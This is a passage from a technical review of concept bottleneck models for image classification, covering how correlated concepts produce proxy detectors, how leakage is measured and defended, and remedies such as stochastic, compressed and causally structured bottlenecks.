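Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. One model, trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89, had good accuracy for both shapes on test images with the same correlation. Three other measures indicated a problem with the icosphere: accuracy on images with only one of the two shapes, how often erasing the shape turned a correct "present" into "absent", and the "pointing game", which counts how often the most influential point in the image lies on the shape.

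Heidemann and colleagues then trained a network for each of the 15 possible pairs at a correlation of 1, so that the two shapes always appeared together. The table gives accuracy on uncorrelated images for five of the pairs.

| Pair that always appeared together | First shape | Second shape | Other shapes below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | sphere, 82.3% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | cylinder, 77.2% |
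| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | none |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | none |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | none |

The lowest figures look worse than guessing, probably because some detectors respond to a different shape from the one they are meant to detect. If each image contains two, three or four of six shapes, with each number equally common, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in about 44% of images. An icosphere detector that responded only to the torus would therefore score about 44%, close to the 43.1% observed.

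The correlation also lowered accuracy for shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with tori, the network failed to learn cubes and got worse at recognizing cylinders. Heidemann and colleagues think that similar shapes normally share features inside the network, and that these features are missing if the network never learns one of the shapes. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy for cylinders from 77.2% to 98.3%, which supports this explanation, but it did not generally restore accuracy for the correlated shapes themselves.

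For those, they tried giving more weight in training to errors on images with only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.88, multiplying the penalty by 12 raised accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, multiplying it by 14 raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%. The gains for cubes were similar. This remedy takes little effort, but it can't be used at a correlation of 1, where no image has only one of the shapes. It also dealt with one planted pair at a time, whereas the bird data has over a hundred strongly correlated pairs, and an image that separates one pair may reinforce the link between two other concepts.

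### Where the detectors look

A saliency map can show which pixels influenced a concept score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made such maps for the bird models of Koh and colleagues, using images whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. For "wing pattern", the influential pixels covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. Jointly and independently trained models both had the problem, so it doesn't come only from training the concept detector to help predict the label. However, the maps show only a few examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

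Raman and colleagues changed the images instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine whether the concept is present, and say that a detector respects locality if changes elsewhere leave its score alone. Write $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ for the region of concept $j$ in image $x$ and $g_j$ for its score. Their strictest test is the largest change in score that anyone can cause from outside the region, averaged over the $k$ concepts:

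$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\; \max_{x'} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big| \quad \text{where } x' \text{ equals } x \text{ inside } \mathcal{L}_j(x).$$

The test used artificial images with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape at one position did not predict the shape at another, so there was no shortcut to learn, and every detector reached perfect accuracy. Even so, the most damaging changes found outside the region moved the scores by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on altered images brought the shift below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

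This shows that the detectors are fragile, but it is weaker evidence that they normally rely on the wrong part of the image, because image networks in general are vulnerable to changes designed to cause errors. In a milder test, the detectors mostly used the right shape. When Raman and colleagues blanked out parts of the artificial images, the score of a seven-layer CBM changed by 0.500 on average if they covered the concept's own region and by 0.052 if they covered another concept's.

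In photographs of birds, covering a concept's own region changed its score by 0.113, almost as much as covering the region of an unrelated concept did (0.107). Blacking out a bird's tail, for example, did not stop the model from predicting the tail's colour. For everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. On the birds, the scores of a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector, changed little in either case (0.035 and 0.034). *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that removing the background can affect concept predictions as well as final labels.

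Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make such detectors possible. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has to guess another. Call the value of a known concept a clue if the unknown concept takes a particular value at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the time when the clue occurs. With $s$ clues, each present in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, some detector that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

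$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s .$$

The second term is the chance that an image contains no clue, calculated as if the clues occurred independently. With ten clues, each right 95% of the time and present in 30% of images, the bound is about 0.08. A detector for tail colour could then be 92% accurate without using the tail.

An obvious remedy is to compute each concept score from one small patch, so that the detector cannot use the rest of the image. When Saralajew and colleagues tried this, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotators' records support. However, the highest-scoring patches were still often the wrong ones. Detectors trained on majority-vote labels used the bird's head for concepts about its body, wings and tail.

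Outlines of the correct region can help with that. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a CEM that correctly reports a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, although its strongest evidence lies on the lamp's stem and on the background, respectively. Their own model learns from annotated regions, and its evidence peaked in the right place more often than that of the best earlier method, by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points across six datasets. They warn that even a well-placed peak doesn't prove the evidence comes from that region, because the features a deep network computes for one location can contain information from elsewhere in the image. They therefore also train the score to drop when the correct region is obscured and to stay steady when another region is.

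### Scores that carry too much information

A detector can use the right part of the image and still produce a misleading score if the score contains more than the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues tested for this by giving each knee model only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Joint CBMs with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. A "bone spur" score couldn't predict the grade that accurately if it recorded only bone spurs. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those from the true concepts, so Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training.

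Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a detector for the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". Since both concepts were absent from every image, their true values were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflect how close each image is to the detector's boundary for a four or a five, and that closeness differs from digit to digit.

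An incomplete concept set makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allowed an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.875, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the missing one. In a further test, forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated inside the model did not solve the problem, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

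Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of the extra information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with unrounded scores were highly accurate on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Rounding lowered accuracy to about 0.5, as expected with unrelated concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe simple images quite well.

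### Measuring leakage

Mutual information gives these observations a precise form. The entropy $H(y)$ measures how uncertain the label $y$ is, and the mutual information $I(a;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid a)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces that uncertainty. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use it to define two scores. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept $\hat c_i$ has about the label, compared with the true concept $c_i$:

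$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts have about each other. Write $N(a,b)$ for the normalised mutual information of two concepts, which is $I(a;b)$ divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. The score is then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

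Both scores range from 0 to 1, and averaging them over concepts or pairs gives scores for a whole model. The subtraction matters because true concepts are supposed to predict the label and are often related to each other, so only the excess counts as leakage.

In the invented skin lesions from earlier, pigment network and streaks had a correlation of 0.9, and the streaks detector responded only to the network. The true streaks and the false streaks score are equally informative about whether the lesion needs a biopsy, so concepts-task leakage is 0. If the model also detects the network correctly, its two scores are identical and their normalised mutual information is 1, compared with 0.71 for the true concepts. Interconcept leakage is therefore 0.29. If the detector had responded to a ruler instead, there would be no "ruler" score to compare it with. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*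 (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure, $I(y;\hat c \mid c)$, the information the predicted concepts add about the label once the true ones are known. It would also be 0 here, because the true concepts already determine whether a biopsy is needed. A detector can therefore be a pure proxy without any task leakage, and a low leakage score doesn't show that it detects the right concept.

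Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with a model's shortfall in accuracy after a person corrects every concept. They calculated this shortfall as the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor after all the corrections. In one comparison on artificial images, two models had perfect concept and label accuracy, but after full correction one had no shortfall and the other had a shortfall of 67.4 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on simple shapes.

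A large shortfall shows leakage. The corrected values contain everything the concepts are supposed to convey, and a predictor trained on them can use them well. If the model's own predictor can't use them well, it must have learned to rely on something else in the scores. This assumes that the corrected values are on the same scale as the scores the predictor learned from, which is not guaranteed for the raw scores in most of Koh and colleagues' bird models.

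Good results after correction don't rule out leakage. A label predictor may handle true values well and still use the extra information when the scores aren't corrected, and correcting all the scores removes the information that the test is meant to find. Training a CEM with corrected concepts can also hide leakage, because the model learns to respond well to them while its vectors still carry extra information about the label. Parisini and colleagues found that in such models, more leakage can even accompany better results after correction.

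They trace leakage to several causes, including weak training on the concepts, representations that can hold more than a yes or no, and an incomplete concept set. They illustrate an incomplete set with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the biopsy concepts, so the model may encode spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes what the model has inferred about spread. Espinosa Zarlenga argues, however, that some leakage is useful when the concept set is incomplete.

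### The reply that the data are at fault

Much of this evidence comes from the bird dataset, whose labels were set by majority vote. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to that dataset rather than to the design of CBMs. They made 10,000 images of three playing cards each, in which each card was a concept and the poker hand was the label. Every label was correct and every labelled card was visible.

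When the cards varied freely, the detectors used the right ones. For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive influence came from the named card, compared with 30% to 40% in an ordinary network, which is about what an even spread over three cards would give. Furby and colleagues then made a version with a single fixed set of three cards for each type of hand. The two and the four of hearts, for instance, appeared only in the straight flush, so they always appeared together. Most detectors in this version no longer focused on their own card. The main exceptions were those for the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands. The problem could not be detected from concept accuracy, which was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the versions that had worked.

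The comparison was repeated on chest x-rays. With the original labels, which vary from patient to patient, different concepts produced different saliency maps, many of which overlapped the regions that radiologists had outlined. When only images with one fixed combination of findings were kept, all the concepts highlighted much the same area. But even with the original labels, the share of influence inside the outlined regions never reached 40%, and for some concepts, such as lung opacity, the fixed combination did better. The fixed sets were also much smaller (the smallest had 636 images, while the original had over 220,000), so part of the difference may come from the amount of data.

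The reply is convincing but limited. It fits the shape experiments of Heidemann and colleagues, and Raman and colleagues also found that scores became steadier when the training data included more combinations of concepts. Correlated data, rather than the bottleneck itself, therefore cause much of the problem. But developers can't randomize diseases the way they can playing cards. When an illness produces two findings together, there may be too few patients with only one of them to train on.

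### Concept labels made by machines

Many recent CBMs get their concept labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. In principle, such a model can label each photograph separately instead of giving a whole species the same labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three of these models with human labels. On birds, the best model had a precision of 97% (few false reports) and a recall of 90% (few missed concepts). On celebrity faces, no model exceeded 69% on either measure, and on simple artificial images of 3D objects, the best precision was 32%.

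Poor concepts did not always lead to poor decisions. On the faces, the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. A "label-free" CBM, which learns from a vision-language model's similarity scores, scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of label accuracy, compared with 0.95 for a CBM trained on human labels. Its AUC for the concepts was only 0.41, compared with 0.75. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which is odd, so these figures are best read as a comparison between the models. Leakage depended on the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model with machine-made labels had a leakage score of 0.92 on faces and 0.02 on birds, while the standard CBM scored 0.41 and 0.10.

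Debole and colleagues chose fairly small vision-language models because larger ones are expensive to run on whole datasets. Newer models would probably label more accurately, but that would fix only part of the problem. If streaks and pigment network nearly always appear together, a detector trained on perfect labels can still use one for the other. Labelling errors may add further correlations. The label-free bottleneck that Raman and colleagues tested on birds was no better at locality. Its scores changed by 0.053 when they covered the concept's region and by 0.052 when they covered another region. Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar test by Jeon and colleagues, in which the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

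Another approach is to build a concept bottleneck that copies an existing model. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained "teacher" network and a large pool of unnamed patterns found in the activations of the network beneath it. It repeatedly adds the pattern that most reduces the disagreement between the bottleneck and the teacher, and names the chosen patterns at the end. The resulting bottleneck can match the teacher's accuracy with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. But Stammer and colleagues point out that it will also reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on, and that even a well-named concept may influence the decision for the wrong reason.

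They expect a short list of concepts to make shortcuts easier for people to spot. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The list can also be long. On skin lesions, the only medical imaging task they tried, the bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

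## The case that correlated information can be useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing everything from a concept score except the concept itself is the wrong response to the sceptics' evidence, because under realistic conditions it produces models too inaccurate to use.

A list of concepts is complete if the image $X$ adds almost nothing about the label $Y$ beyond what the true concepts $C$ already provide, so that $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$. Few real lists come close, because nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need, and labelling each one on every image is expensive. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly if its label predictor receives only the scores of the listed concepts. Language models can write longer lists, but CBMs built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Developers must therefore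 either let other information reach the label predictor or accept lower accuracy, which users rarely want.

### When leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Suppose the model's representation $\hat C_i$ of concept $i$ has a part $\bar C_i$ that changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$ that does not. Write $R$ for all the remainders together. Sufficiency means that they hold whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts:

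$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Localisation means that a concept's own information about the label lies in the part that a correction changes:

$$I\big(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{\text{rest}}\big) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{\text{rest}}),$$

with "rest" standing for all the other concepts. If the remainder held a second copy of the concept, the left side would be close to zero, and correcting the concept would give the label predictor nothing new.

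To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It measures the label predictor's error after a simulated user has corrected every concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ L_Y\big( f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y \big) \Big],$$

where $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the representation of image $x$ with the true concept values put in. Assume that these corrections leave $R$ alone and that the label predictor is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities. The lowest loss it can reach is then

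$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The data fix $H(Y \mid C)$, so training can lower the loss further only by raising $I(Y;R \mid C)$, as sufficiency requires.

No such proof exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and so don't copy a concept into the remainder when the loss already supplies its true value. In an experiment that supports this, an ordinary network learned to classify birds with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values. Although nothing trained those neurons to predict the concepts, they came to track them with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting the neurons' values improved the network's decisions. But Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a model can satisfy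 localisation exactly and sufficiency almost exactly and still get worse when a user corrects it.

### Twenty-two concepts for 200 species

The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. Using these, an independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid CBM, whose label predictor also receives 500 unnamed activations, reached 73.3% when trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent CBM's, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. Correcting the hybrid's concepts did not improve its decisions when it was trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, but with this loss, several corrections raised its accuracy above what the independent CBM reached with every concept corrected.

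Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.31 of them on average, while two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01. This suggests that the hybrid trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ uses the named concepts much as an independent CBM does. But the comparison leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. A hundred unnamed activations, each with a tenth of the weight of a leading concept, can outweigh all five leading concepts if their contributions have the same sign. The 25.7-percentage-point accuracy gap suggests that the unnamed activations matter a good deal.

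The bird results are also weaker evidence about incomplete concept lists than they seem. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) shortened the bird list in the same way and gave a linear classifier the true values of the remaining 22 concepts. It identified 84.9% of the birds, more than the hybrid did. Much of the strict model's shortfall must therefore come from errors in its concept scores rather than from missing concepts.

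Marcou and colleagues give a better example using a set of animal photographs, whose list of concepts they cut from 85 to nine. Predictions from the true values of those nine concepts were 76.2% accurate. A CBM with yes-or-no scores reached 68.2%, and a model with additional unnamed variables reached 91.8%. The last model almost certainly used information that the nine concepts don't contain.

### Shortcuts and the person who relies on the explanation

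Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as legitimate the worry that leakage may make it easier for a model to learn shortcuts, but replies that all deep networks learn them, so the problem is one for general robustness research and not specific to concept models. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that partial explanations are still useful. When the concept list is incomplete, a strict model can't fully explain the label either, and it is less accurate.

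This is a fair defence of leaky models as predictors, but it is much less useful to a dermatologist who has to decide whether "streaks" is a good reason for a biopsy. If a concept model has learned a shortcut, the reason it gives her may have little to do with its decision, and she may trust the decision more than if an ordinary network had learned the same shortcut and given no reason.

A sufficient representation can even have to include a shortcut. For example, a ruler beside a suspicious lesion carries information about the label that the listed concepts don't, so it counts towards $I(Y;X \mid C)$. The definition of sufficiency doesn't distinguish the ruler from a real sign of melanoma that someone forgot to list. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ can't expose a proxy either. In a hybrid CBM, it overwrites the streaks score before calculating the error, so the error doesn't depend on whether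 that score came from streaks or from the pigment network.

Unnamed information can also make corrections less effective. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to test images and then corrected every concept. A standard CBM was then equally accurate on noisy and clean images, because the corrections had replaced all of its scores. A CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images because its vectors still carried extra information from the image, which the noise had corrupted. In practice, a model might misclassify a noisy x-ray even after a radiologist who can still read it has corrected the model's concepts.

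Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the detector is unsure. The vector for a concept that is present, for example, is

$$\bar c_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i(x),$$

where $\bar c_i$ is the same for every image, $r_i(x)$ is the extra information from this image, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability. At a probability of 50% the extra information disappears. At 99%, 92% of it remains. This suits noise, which makes detectors less certain. It is less likely to help with proxies, since a detector that mistakes a clear pigment network for streaks can be both confident and wrong.

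Developers could at least tell users how much of each decision came from the hybrid CBM's unnamed activations. This is easy to calculate because the model's label predictor adds up weighted inputs.

### Letting one correction change several concepts

Correlations can also save users work. A warbler whose main colour is yellow probably has a yellow crown too, but if a user tells a standard concept bottleneck model the main colour, the crown's score stays the same. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that updates both.

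Their concept detector works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each image it predicts a mean logit for every concept, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the logits vary together. When a user corrects a set of concepts $S$, setting their logits to $\eta'_S$, the mean logits of the others move to

$$\bar\mu = \mu_{\setminus S} + \Sigma_{\setminus S,S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S),$$

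where $\setminus S$ stands for the concepts the user did not correct. A large correction therefore moves strongly correlated concepts a long way and unrelated ones not at all. The label predictor receives only yes-or-no values sampled from these logits, which limits leakage. A penalty on the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ discourages links that the data don't clearly support.

Before any corrections, the stochastic CBM identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a standard CBM with yes-or-no scores. Its probabilities were also more reliable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 4.9% to 2.2%. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues simulated corrections, accuracy rose faster in the stochastic CBM than in the other models, especially over the first few corrections. However, when they corrected CIFAR-10 concepts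 in random order, the first gains in concept accuracy did not directly improve label accuracy. A slower model that predicts concepts one after another also matched or overtook the stochastic CBM once the simulated user had corrected nearly every concept.

Developers can add the covariance to a finished CBM without changing the rest of it. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this in about 12 minutes, whereas training a stochastic CBM from scratch took more than two hours. Average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections was 0.955 for the standard CBM, 0.968 with the added covariance and 0.970 when training also included simulated corrections. Switching off the covariance restores the original predictions, which could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already approved.

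The bird dataset favours this method. Its labels come from majority votes, and the same 200 species appear in training and testing, so no test bird has labels that differ from its species' pattern.

### One correction, two patients

Take an invented chest x-ray model and two of its concepts, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. For two different patients it gives both concepts a mean logit of −1, or a probability of 27%. Each logit has a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3.2, so their correlation is 0.8. In both cases a radiologist sees that the heart is enlarged and corrects that score, which sets its logit to 3 (95%). The logit for fluid becomes

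$$-1 + \frac{3.2}{4}\,\big(3 - (-1)\big) = 2.2 ,$$

or a probability of 90%.

| | Fluid in the lungs? | Fluid score, standard CBM | Fluid score, stochastic CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | yes | 27%: wrong | 90%: right |
| Patient B | no | 27%: right | 90%: wrong |

Patient A has heart failure, and the detector missed both signs in a faint image, so correcting one score also fixed the other. Patient B's heart has grown after years of high blood pressure, but the lungs are clear. For Patient B, an accurate correction made a right score wrong, and the explanation now lists fluid that neither the radiologist nor the detector found. This mistake is also easy to miss, because a common way to choose the next concept to check is to pick the one with a probability closest to 50%, and the update moved the probability of fluid further from 50%.

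Whether updating helps overall depends on how many patients resemble A. If 80 of every 100 such patients have fluid in their lungs, the update corrects 80 scores and makes 20 worse. At a clinic where only 30 of every 100 have it, the update corrects 30 and makes 70 worse. Because the covariance can vary from image to image, a model could learn to make a smaller update for patients like B, but only if its training data included enough of them.

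Marcou and colleagues extend the update to unnamed variables. With 22 bird concepts, their model identified 68.2% of the birds, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic CBM without unnamed variables. They too needed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, because when they left it out and used 500 unnamed variables, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy. In this design, a correction can also push an unnamed variable the wrong way, and no radiologist could notice because the variable has no name to check against the image.

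### How well models capture relations between concepts

Stochastic CBMs learn the relations between concepts explicitly. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) tested whether other methods learn these relations without modelling them explicitly. It represented each concept by its CAV, or by its average vector in a CEM, and looked at which concepts lay closest together. In one test, every handwritten digit had its own colour. The CAVs matched each digit with its colour, but the CEM's vectors failed to do this for 13% of concepts.

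In the bird data, each concept's three nearest neighbours overlapped with the three concepts that had the most similar effect on the predicted species by 8% for CAVs and 6% for the CEM, when chance would give about 3%. Vectors built directly from the concept labels reached 73%. Retraining from a different random start preserved only 1% of the neighbours for CAVs and 3% for the CEM. These results seem to conflict with the evidence that bird detectors exploit correlations between concepts. A possible explanation is that a detector can rely on a correlation without placing the two concepts' vectors close together, in which case inspecting the vectors would not reveal that reliance.

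Raman and colleagues then used the relations to estimate each concept a user hadn't supplied from the most similar ones the user had. When the similarities came from the concept labels, this raised a CEM's accuracy on birds if the user had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts. When they came from CAVs or from the CEM itself, accuracy fell by up to 10%. On chest x-rays, supplying true concepts didn't seem to improve accuracy, possibly because the training sample was small.

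One proposed example of a relation worth learning is that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. The relation is real, but it reflects how hospitals treat these patients, not what a lesion looks like. If a radiologist confirms that a breathing tube is present, a model that uses this relation will raise its score for lesions, even for patients who need the tube for another reason.

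### Compressing the concepts instead

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, take the opposite approach and try to squeeze unneeded information out of the concepts. Their training maximises

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C),$$

where $Z$ stands for the network's internal features and $C$ here for the predicted concepts. The first two terms keep the concepts tied to the features and informative about the label. The last penalises all the information that the concepts hold about the image, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers can add this to many kinds of CBM without changing the design.

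The table gives results on birds for three kinds of model, each with and without the penalty. Impurity measures how much better a concept's representation predicts other concepts than the concept's true value does, so lower is better.

| Model | Species accuracy | Impurity, all concepts | Impurity, most predictive half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 | 16.29 → 13.23 |
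| Independent CBM, yes-or-no scores | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 | 14.27 → 14.00 |
| CEM trained with corrections | 75.9% → 77.3% | 8.74 → 6.07 | 20.85 → 18.04 |

On a set of everyday objects, the joint CBM's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to an ordinary network's 86.6%. On animals the differences were small, and some models got slightly worse. With the penalty, accuracy also rose steadily as Galliamov and colleagues corrected more bird concepts, whereas joint CBMs without it got worse partway through.

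These are good results for such a simple addition, but compression may not have produced them. Galliamov and colleagues found that standard CBMs leaked more than the versions trained with the penalty but kept less information about the image. They attribute this to standard CBMs also discarding detail that the label depends on. They also tried six values of $\beta$, with inconclusive results. The impurity scores also give Espinosa Zarlenga some support, since removing half the concepts raised the joint CBM's impurity more than sixfold even with the penalty.

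Compression doesn't remove proxies either. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented skin lesions, accurate scores for pigment network and streaks together hold 1.29 bits of information about the image. If the streaks score repeats the network score, the two hold 1 bit. The penalty on $I(X;C)$ is therefore lower for the proxy, and the proxy disagrees with the concept labels only on the 5% of images that show one concept without the other.

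## The case for building knowledge in and retraining

Extra capacity and compression do little to stop a detector from relying on a proxy. Some researchers conclude that a person has to decide which correlations a model should rely on, because the data can't determine this. Developers can fix in advance which concepts may influence which labels. KnoBo's expected signs are a mild version of this, since they only penalise an implausible weight, while stricter methods forbid the link altogether. Once someone has recognised a spurious concept, developers can also delete it and retrain the model on data in which it no longer predicts the label.

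### A causal graph between concepts

In a standard CBM, every concept feeds straight into the label. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this can mislead. If a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a reader may conclude that coughing less would lower the risk. Their model arranges the concepts in a causal graph instead, where an arrow from one concept to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. It then computes each concept from its causes:

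$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j ,$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ are the causes of concept $i$, and a further network calculates the weights $\theta_{ij}$ afresh for each image $x$. Concepts with no causes in the graph come straight from the image. The label is one more node, so a concept can affect it only along a path of arrows.

Few developers already have such a graph, so De Felice and colleagues automate its construction. A search program starts with no links, adds those that most improve the fit to the concept labels, and then removes any that are unnecessary. Data alone often can't show which way a link points, so the search leaves those links without a direction. For each of them, a language model then uses passages from web pages and research abstracts to judge whether the first concept causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other.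 The method queries the model ten times per link, takes the most frequent answer, and deletes the link if that answer is "neither".

The tests used five artificial datasets with known graphs. For a network of proteins in human cells with 17 true links, the language model cut the number of mistaken links from 17 to 7. On three other networks it removed one to three mistakes, and on a network for forecasting hail it removed none of the 22. The language model was far worse without the search. When used on every pair in a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables, it made 543 mistakes, compared with 13 for the search alone. The language model is therefore useful for checking a short list of doubtful links, but it never checks a spurious link to which the search has already given a direction.

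The most relevant test uses coloured handwritten digits. In training, every odd digit is green and every even digit is red or blue. The test images reverse this, so the even digits are green. The concepts are the number and its colour, and the label is whether the number is odd. The search linked colour to oddness, and the language model correctly deleted the link.

The new model still failed on the reversed images, as did every model that De Felice and colleagues compared it with, because all the detectors had learned the colour shortcut. When the researchers replaced the predicted number with the true one, the new model's accuracy rose to about 90%, a larger gain than in any other model. The other models still linked colour to oddness, which biased their decisions towards the wrong answer.

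This is a narrow success, because a person who can supply the number already knows whether it is odd. An accuracy of 90% is also rather low when the corrected number determines the answer. Judging by the formula, the reason may be that the weight on the number still comes from the image, including its colour, even though the graph removes colour as a cause of oddness. The result also depends on perfect corrections. On the artificial robot images of Skirzyński and colleagues, correcting every uncertain concept raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% with perfect corrections and to 86.0% with an expert's, but lowered it to 83.6% with a language model's.

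The graph does guarantee that a concept's score cannot affect the decision once a user fixes the only concept it acts through. De Felice and colleagues invented a biased hiring rule for photographs of celebrities, in which attractiveness makes a person "qualified" and only qualified people get the job. In the graph, attractiveness affects hiring only through "qualified", so the attractiveness score had no effect on the decision once a user fixed the value of "qualified". In a standard CBM with a linear label predictor, fixing "qualified" raised the effect of attractiveness from 12.3% to 21.9%. The guarantee does not cover the face itself, which can still influence the weights.

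De Felice and colleagues prove that those weights let the model approximate any function of the image, whatever its graph looks like. When they flipped, added or removed links at random, accuracy hardly changed, even with every link altered (61.4% on the patient-monitoring data, against 61.9% with 5% of links altered). They present this as robustness, but it also means that accuracy can't be used to detect a wrong graph.

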